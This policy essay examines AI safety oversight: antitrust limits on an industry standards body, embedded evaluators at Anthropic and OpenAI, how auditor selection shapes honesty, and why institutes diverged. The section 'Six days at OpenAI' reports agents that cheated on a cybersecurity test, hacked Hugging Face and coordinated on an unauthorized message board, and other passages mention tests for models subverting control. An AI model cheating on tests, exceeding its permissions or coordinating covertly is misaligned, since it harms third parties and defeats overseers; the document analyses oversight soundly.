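Public supervision has protected Wall Street's self-regulators from many antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let exchanges fix commissions, which would normally be a plain violation of antitrust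 law, because the SEC actively supervised the rates.

A private standards body has less protection. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because a volunteer from a leading manufacturer had helped draft an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of a rival's boiler device. SAFA would run the same risk if company employees helped it decide that a competitor's model was unsafe. A 2004 law reduces damages for standards bodies that notify the government of their work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

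This is already a practical problem for SAFA's founders. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss slowing down. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House Accord might serve this purpose, because under it the companies will meet regularly to set standards. That seems optimistic, because although the Justice Department can promise not to sue, a voluntary accord doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

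An older law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might help more. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement for national defense, if the government has approved the agreement and monitors it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To rely on it, SAFA would have to accept government oversight, which its current plan leaves out.

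### Who would write the rules, and for whom?

The Canadian developer Cohere objects to a few firms setting rules for the whole industry. Even a sensible rule can favor the companies that wrote it. If a review cost $5 million per model, one review would take 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but 5% for a developer with $100 million. 李 reports a similar worry that SAFA could shut out makers of open models, which anyone can download.

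SAFA's planners expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations. This reduces the burden on those developers but encourages free riding, because a careless company could stay outside. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. SAFA would also set the threshold at which a model needs evaluation, so its founders would have a say in when their competitors come under its rules. FINRA avoids much of these problems by including nearly every firm, reserving elected seats for small firms and submitting its rules to the SEC.

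Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, has criticized the self-regulatory approach, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators that depend on AI companies' money to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. If the law made a single body responsible for evaluating AI systems, developers could not shop around, but they could still press it for easier standards.

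A Council on Foreign Relations article recommends using money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, so that no company could buy influence over the definition of "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. This would remove one of the main conflicts of interest, although someone would have to find the outside money every year. The article also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

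Foreign governments may not accept its judgments either. The Council on Foreign Relations expects American allies to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American body as an authority on international standards. On September 22, two days before The Information reported on SAFA, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan.

### A private board or a public agency?

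In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator controlled by the White House. The removal of Collin Burns and the halt to the US center's publications support his concern about political control. Placing a self-regulator under the SEC would only partly address this concern, because in February 2025 Trump ordered the SEC and other independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law.

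The Financial Accounting Standards Board is probably the best existing example of a private standards board. It writes the accounting rules for American companies, and the SEC enforces them. It once depended partly on voluntary contributions, but since 2002 the law has required listed companies to fund it. Even this board has given way to pressure. In 1994 it dropped a proposal to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, after companies protested and the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the plan. It required this in 2004, after several large accounting scandals.

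Amodei prefers a public agency with legal powers, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). His June proposal would require outside audits of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, according to Coin Insider. The audits would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could block a dangerous model or reverse its release, and Axios reports that he wants the agency to have this power from its first day.

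A statute would solve several problems that SAFA can't solve alone. Developers could not escape the rules by refusing to join, the government would have a clear right to test models, and a company that obeyed an order to delay a release would face little antitrust risk. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that industry self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

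The FAA shows that a legal mandate doesn't guarantee independence from industry. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff and expertise to do it all. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and supervised it poorly. An AI agency would be even more tempted to rely on company experts. It would also have to work much faster. Certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years, while Robinson says AI companies now release new generations of models within weeks of each other.

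Public promises might give SAFA some legal force in the meantime. If a company told customers that it followed SAFA's standards but did not, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. This approach would not let the FTC act against a company that had promised nothing or strengthen a standard that was too weak. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

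Some politicians want to go further. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write standards for potentially catastrophic systems and require independent audits before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, with a new regulator to enforce them and its AI Safety Institute to provide technical expertise (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The government has not yet published a bill or decided which companies the rules would cover or how large the penalties would be.

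In Washington, much depends on Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force is considering compulsory incident reporting. The force has 120 days from October 4, or until February 1, 2027, to send the president its recommendations. SAFA's founders hope to have their body running at about the same time.

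## Where do non-profit evaluators, paid auditors and public-private consortia fit?

SAFA's founders hoped it would certify auditors, but outside groups had started checking AI companies from within before it existed. By late 2026, a non-profit had desks at Anthropic, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, and six companies had promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators. These arrangements are neither industry-led bodies nor state institutes, and the same is true of the consortia in which companies and officials write test methods together. In most of these auditing arrangements, the company still chooses who checks it, and evidence from older kinds of auditing suggests that this choice matters a lot.

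### METR: no company money, but company access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano had founded that center, also a non-profit, before he joined the US center.

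METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says it has never accepted money from an AI company, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. The EU AI Office also pays it a small amount for technical help, so METR is a private organization with some public funding.

These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs things that only the companies can supply: access to unreleased models and a lot of free use of released ones. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that because it depends on good working relationships with companies, it offered them a way to leave the project silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither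 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and few organizations would admit this much, but the admission confirms that a company can influence an evaluator without paying it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors. He also thinks that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

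### Six days at OpenAI

METR's best-known investigation examined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked the company in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

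OpenAI let three researchers examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on loan from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI at first allowed only two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

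Some of the terms were good. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and according to the report's redaction statement, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. But the investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to the report's opening, which an Argentine university reposted as *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

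So the report is fairly good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had responded properly. METR could only ask for more time, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and decide for itself when it has finished.

### What "employee-like access" turned out to mean

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

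Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can then object in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

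Anthropic withholds the models' design because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR has agreed to keep its team's work secret even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This precaution is sensible, but it means fewer people at METR can notice when the team has missed something.

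Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

The consulting firm Accenture is a stranger choice, since it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Under the terms of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, which would rule Accenture out. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but its partners would probably still prefer not to upset Anthropic.

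OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is more of a contractor than an inspector.

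Apollo's terms are the easiest to judge because they are fairly detailed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

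Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones criticizes the program more harshly, but its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

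The limits on conversation matter more because OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

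On these terms, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its pledge than OpenAI has. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily letting in credible evaluators but has not met Altman's commitment.

### Conclusions without the evidence

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review begun before the embedding program, Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview its researchers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

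METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published this while depending on Anthropic for access, which is good evidence of actual independence.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't see most of the evidence behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious if faster development is itself the danger. A state institute could read the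 unredacted evidence in confidence and announce whether it supports METR's conclusions.

Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Financial auditors can check a company's books against accounting rules, but AI evaluators often have to decide what the rules should be, so readers need to see their reasoning as well as their verdict.

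### Audits by law and by accord

An auditor checks whether a company has done what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. Several American proposals would make such audits routine for AI companies, but they would mostly let the companies choose their own auditors.

SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Presumably, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and the auditor would not need a state license.

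Two California bills focus more on licensing. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the state attorney general would license private organizations to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate and from which organization, and certified developers would have some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it may also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could revoke that certifier's license, but only if someone noticed the problem in time.

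AB 1405, also from 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enroll before doing audits that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct. The developer would still choose an auditor from the register and pay for the audit. The draft Great American AI Act would create a similar national system, with the US center licensing the auditors.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The accord includes no licensing. It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Companies will also pay the auditor or evaluator, unless they use a non-profit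 that covers its own costs.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The accord creates no legal duties, although, according to its text, lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

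On December 3, administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, the companies are to hire an auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by the same day, according to CNA. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before there are minimum standards for them to check. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. OpenAI, at least, should easily meet the auditor deadline, because it counts its four assessors toward its commitments under the Accord.

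### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required many polluting plants there to have a yearly environmental audit. The state's pollution regulator licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. At 233 randomly chosen plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The other 240 plants kept the old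 system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the problem was incentives rather than incompetence.

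Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | State regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment | Central pool | State regulator |
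| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No state license |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | The developer | Presumably the developer | Attorney general |
| California AB 1405, 2025 text | The developer, from a register | The developer | A state agency keeps the register |
| Great American AI Act, draft | The developer | The developer | The US center |
| White House Accord | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Nobody |

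The dishonest auditors in Gujarat were all licensed. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on certifying auditors, including SAFA's, because a license can show that an auditor is competent without giving them a reason to be honest. None of the American arrangements in the table includes random assignment of auditors or a central pool.

The trial is an imperfect guide to AI. It changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fee, the repeat measurements and the bonus. It also concerned pollution, which a second engineer can measure with the same instrument. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model is deceptive, a third may be unable to settle the question.

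Gujarat also had many auditors, while only a few organizations can examine a frontier model properly. Assigning them at random would sometimes send a biosecurity group to study reinforcement learning. It would also expose each company's secrets to more people who work for its rivals. And the plants had a reason to clean up after an honest report, because a regulator could close them. Under the Accord, a bad report would mainly harm an AI company's reputation.

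The repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could redo a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, without access to the whole company. A central pool of money to pay evaluators also looks feasible, since Anthropic has already said it would prefer one to paying Accenture itself. The pool would do less for METR, which takes no fees. Companies influence METR through their power to choose it and grant it access, and only a right of access would remove that influence.

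### Consortia and mixed institutes

NIST launched its AI Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and it is still active, with over 280. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute their own staff and expertise. US law allows the government to supply staff, equipment and laboratories under such agreements, but not to give the members money. METR lists itself as a member, using the consortium's old name.

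Frontier developers have less control over the consortium than over the Forum, because NIST sets the agenda and the other members include universities and smaller firms. But a large developer can spare ten engineers to work on a draft, while a consumer group may struggle to send one person. Without published meeting records, outsiders can't tell whose suggestions ended up in the consortium's methods. The methods are voluntary, although they may later become the standards that auditors apply.

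Other countries have mixed the public and private sides within their national institutes. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Some of its members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also build large models, so even a fully state-backed network can include developers with a stake in the results.

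Canada's institute is closer to a research funder. The federal government founded it in November 2024 with C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects the government requests, while CIFAR, a research charity, runs a separate program for outside scientists. CIFAR's role gives those scientists some distance from ministers, though the government still funds the program.

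India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 with a "hub and spoke" design, in which a government hub coordinates work at universities and other partners. This lets India use existing experts without outbidding AI companies for them. But the partners may have their own ties to industry, and a small hub could struggle to check their work.

| Arrangement | Public part | Private part | Where the two-way division fails |
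|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Some money from UK AISI and the EU AI Office | Founding, staff and most of the funding | Neither companies nor a state run it, but companies control its access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | None known | Outside staff; OpenAI sets the rules of access | The evaluators publish their own reports about a company that limits what they can see |
| Accenture at Anthropic | None | Anthropic chooses and pays | An outside firm does the checking but has other business with the company |
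| Audits under state bills | A legal duty, a license or a register | Developers choose and usually pay | The state gives private auditors a role, and their clients pick them |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | A request from the president and a timetable | Companies choose auditors and set standards | The government backs the promises but can't enforce them |
| US consortium | NIST leads and supplies some staff | Members supply experts | Companies help design the tests for their own models |
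| China's network | State-backed members and official support | Few clearly private members | Some state-backed members also develop models |
| Canada's institute | Founding and money | A charity runs part of the research program | The state pays, but outsiders help decide what to study |
| India's institute | Founding and a coordinating hub | Universities and other partners do much of the work | Responsibility is split between the hub and its partners |

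## Do the circumstances of founding explain the differences?

METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the state institutes began in very different ways, which explains some of the differences between them now, such as the funding gap between UK AISI and the US center. Their origins are a poor explanation for what happened to the US center after 2025.

### What the claim means

The strong claim is that the circumstances of a body's founding (who founded it, when, and in response to what) determine its later independence, legitimacy and staffing. If so, bodies that began in the same way should stay similar, and a body should change little unless someone refounds it. Bodies with different founders should differ even if they do the same work under the same rules. A weaker claim, that these circumstances make some outcomes more likely, is more plausible but harder to test with so few bodies, because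 one exception doesn't refute it.

"Founding" has to mean a body's first creation. If reorganizations also counted, the claim that founding explains the differences could never be disproved, because its defenders could attribute any change to the latest reorganization. The Commerce Department gave the US center a new name and new duties in 2025, but the center stayed in NIST and kept most of its old tasks, so this was not a new founding.

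Even a body's original founding can be hard to date. The two governments announced their institutes in the same month, but UK AISI had a head start of about seven months because it grew out of an earlier taskforce.

### Imprinting

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made the classic argument for the importance of founding. His essay *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted as Stinchcombe, 2000) defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to keep pursuing specific goals. This definition includes a political party but not a committee for one candidate's campaign.

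In another reprint, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), he argues that founders can use only the ways of organizing that their society makes possible at the time. The form they choose then tends to last, partly because it still works and partly because of tradition and vested interests. His example is the construction industry, which developed its specialized craftsmen, subcontractors and contracts with customers in European cities before the industrial revolution. This way of building needed fairly dense settlement, enforceable contracts, and workers who could move between employers. Builders in cities still work in much the same way.

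Stinchcombe was writing about kinds of organization, but later researchers applied the idea to individual organizations and called it imprinting. An organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short early period, then keeps them after the surroundings change. Any test of imprinting therefore needs a body whose surroundings have changed. If they haven't, the body may have stayed the same because it still suits them.

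In 2023, only AI companies had frontier models, and few people outside them knew how to test one. Anyone who wanted to start testing quickly had to ask the companies for access and recruit people who had worked there. This could explain why the Forum, UK AISI and the US center all depend on the companies' consent and expertise. Because the bodies founded in 2023 shared these circumstances, explaining how they differ also requires looking at who founded them.

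### Winners, opponents and presidents

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe proposed that the politics of an American government agency's founding explain its design. The groups that win a political fight want an agency that does its job, but they know they may lose the next election. They therefore protect it with detailed laws, professional staff and few political appointees, even if this makes it clumsier. They usually have to compromise with their opponents, who want an agency that politicians can interfere with and critics can delay. Presidents then add their own arrangements to gain control.

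Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on a chapter by Moe, quotes his conclusion that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." According to the notes, he also thought that choices made when an agency is first designed normally last longer and matter more than later ones.

Moe's theory fits H.R. 9363, the bill to write the US center into law, better than it fits the center itself. The bill would give supporters a guarantee that the center exists and opponents a ban on regulatory powers and an expiry date. But the committee approved the bill unanimously, so it is hard to say who the opponents were.

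Congress did not vote on the center in 2023, so no such bargain took place. The Biden administration designed it alone. Moe would expect the result to suit a president who wanted control, and it suited the next president equally well.

A slightly different theory applies to Britain. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) reports a later argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell that written protections are weak in two-party parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily change the law. Politicians there protect a policy by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely and organizing the people who receive them. The British government's early spending on UK AISI resembles the first method, though there is no sign that ministers were thinking about protection.

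### Four rival explanations

The first rival explanation is legal form. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) argues that the way a government structures a regulator, including its relationship with politicians, can affect how it behaves and performs. If legal form is decisive, bodies with the same legal protections should be about equally independent, whoever founded them, and a new statute should change a body's behavior.

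American agencies created without Congress tend to have weak protections. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) examines 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Presidents and department heads created 215 of them by executive or department order. None of those 215 had fixed terms for political appointees, compared with 31% of the agencies created by legislation.

Another possible explanation for the differences is who controls access to models. If so, bodies that need a company's permission for access would be cautious about criticizing that company, whether a minister or a trade association founded them. Bodies would be bolder about models they can download or demand access to.

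A third explanation is that the bodies differ because their tasks differ. If so, bodies that do the same kind of work, such as testing or regulation, should resemble each other. Lewis's study of 423 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 gives this some support. He estimated that, holding other factors constant, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. A body's task can also make it useful to a government that had no part in founding it.

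Later politics may matter more than anything the founders did. If so, a body should change soon after elections, new appointments and political disputes.

These explanations overlap and are hard to separate, because founders usually choose a body's legal form and task. Lewis found that creating an agency by statute raised its chance of surviving for fifty years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Whether the president's party also controlled Congress when the agency began made no significant difference. These results seem to favor legal form over the circumstances of founding.

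But a Congress that distrusts the president has a reason to write stronger protections into an agency's statute. Lewis compared agencies while holding those protections constant, so his results would not include any effect that founding had through them. He also measured survival, not independence. His data did not include research institutions, and he did not count a change of name as the end of an agency, so by his definition the US center has survived.

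### Britain and the United States since 2023

UK AISI and the US center are the most closely matched pair. Both began as units of government departments, without a founding statute or the power to compel a developer. They have the same score for formal independence. The parties that founded them both lost power in elections in 2024.

The new British government kept its institute, narrowed its remit and gave it four years of funding. In the United States, the Trump administration removed a director after four days and stopped the center from publishing model assessments. The two institutes were alike in legal form and control over access, so neither factor can explain this divergence. Their tasks were also similar at first, though the US center later gained duties that UK AISI does not have.

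Later politics explains the differences better than the circumstances of founding do. An election alone doesn't explain them, since both Britain and the United States had one. But the two new governments had different goals, and only the American one had a serious dispute with a frontier developer.

A defender of the founding theory could reply that the two institutes' origins were less similar than their dates suggest. According to Reich, the Biden administration negotiated voluntary access to models with the companies in 2023, then created the American institute to design and run the tests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it when she attended the Bletchley summit. A year later, Trump defeated her in the presidential election. He may therefore have seen the institute as his opponents' project in a way that the new British government did not see UK AISI.

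The timing does not fit this reply well. Two months after Trump took office, Reich said that, as far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary arrangement and most of the institute's staff were still there. He had left in January, so he was partly relying on what others told him. He thought the institute's focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks helped it, because those dangers concerned the new administration as much as the old one. If he was right, the center's task protected it from the politics of its founding, at least for a while. The removal of the director and the halt to publication came more than a year later, during a dispute with Anthropic.

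The circumstances of founding do more to explain the differences in money and staff. By October 2024, before Trump's election, UK AISI had about £100 million to spend by 2030 and dozens of researchers, according to Araujo and colleagues. The American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. This gap existed before the later quarrels, so they can't have caused it.

The British institute took over a funded taskforce, while the American one started with leftover money. These circumstances explain the initial funding gap better than its persistence, since Congress could have narrowed the gap in any later year.

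### One founding, several changes

The US center published a report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 but stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026. The circumstances of its founding were the same throughout, so they can't explain the change by themselves.

This objection also applies to legal form, since the center had no statute in either year. The missing statute explains why the White House could stop publication so easily, but not why it wanted to or why it acted when it did.

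Some features did last. The center is still in NIST, and it still tests mainly for threats to national security, relies on voluntary agreements and gets $10 million a year from Congress. Imprinting would predict this persistence, but these features also suited the new administration and the companies, so nobody had much reason to change them. They would be better evidence of imprinting if they had survived a serious attempt to remove them.

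Howell and Lewis describe an older agency with a similar start. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order in 1941 to fight racial discrimination in the defense industries. He paid for it with discretionary funds because Congress would not have supported it, and it had no power to prosecute. A bill to establish it in statute and give it enforcement powers died in committee. The next four presidents created more agencies with progressively stronger powers.

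This example supports both sides. Roosevelt's weak commission did not stop the government from doing more later, but the stronger powers went to new agencies. Something similar could happen in AI, because the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would put the National Security Agency, not the center, in charge of compulsory testing.

### Industry bodies and accidents

A disaster might frighten companies into founding a tougher body than they would create to get ahead of regulation. INPO, the strict inspection body that American nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, fits this idea. The Forum also fits, since it followed no comparable accident and has no published penalties for its members. Its founders launched it in the summer of 2023, while the White House was negotiating voluntary commitments with developers and the EU was working on the AI Act. They probably expected some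 regulation, though this doesn't prove they wanted to avoid it.

However, the chemical industry's lax Responsible Care program also followed a disaster, the gas leak at Bhopal, so an accident is evidently not enough to make an industry body strict. INPO also had backing from an insurer and from a regulator that tightened its rules after the accident. An accident may therefore improve an industry body mostly by making outsiders stricter.

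Responsible Care also seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution. The program had the same founders and origin in both cases, so its founding can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the kind of danger it was dealing with.

Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, then offer the same five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Forum, which companies founded, and NIST's consortium, which a government agency founded. Giving both the same advice would be odd if their founders largely determined how they could work.

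### Different founders, the same need for consent

State institutes and the Forum both depend on what companies choose to show them, but they are not equally reluctant to criticize those companies. UK AISI has named Anthropic and OpenAI in an unflattering report, while the Forum has published no criticism of a member. Companies' control over access therefore does not by itself determine whether a body criticizes them.

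The founders seem to make a difference here. Neither companies nor a government founded METR. It needs the companies' permission too, but it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. A body may therefore not need a government founder to criticize companies, as long as it does not belong to them.

Who controls a body now may matter more than who founded it. Companies founded the Forum and still appoint its board, so its case can't show which matters more. The history of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, is more helpful. Its predecessor was too close to the dealers it oversaw until the SEC intervened in the 1990s, and FINRA has since imposed large fines on its members. This is only one example, but it suggests that outsiders can make an industry body more independent without founding a new one.

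Access still matters, since METR had to accept redactions of its most informative evidence. The US center's focus on Chinese models doesn't show how much access matters, because politics could explain that focus equally well.

The companies' control over access may also have a less direct effect. Reich often worried that people would treat the institute's narrow tests as a certificate that a model was safe. Araujo and colleagues report a related concern, that voluntary cooperation may weaken the demand for effective regulation. If it did, the tests would help preserve the companies' control over access, regardless of who had founded the testing body.

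The EU AI Office can demand access, so it should eventually provide a good comparison, but its enforcement record is still too short. The EU also began designing its AI law in 2021, before the Bletchley summit, and it wanted a regulator. The office therefore differs from the other bodies in origin, legal form, access and task all at once.

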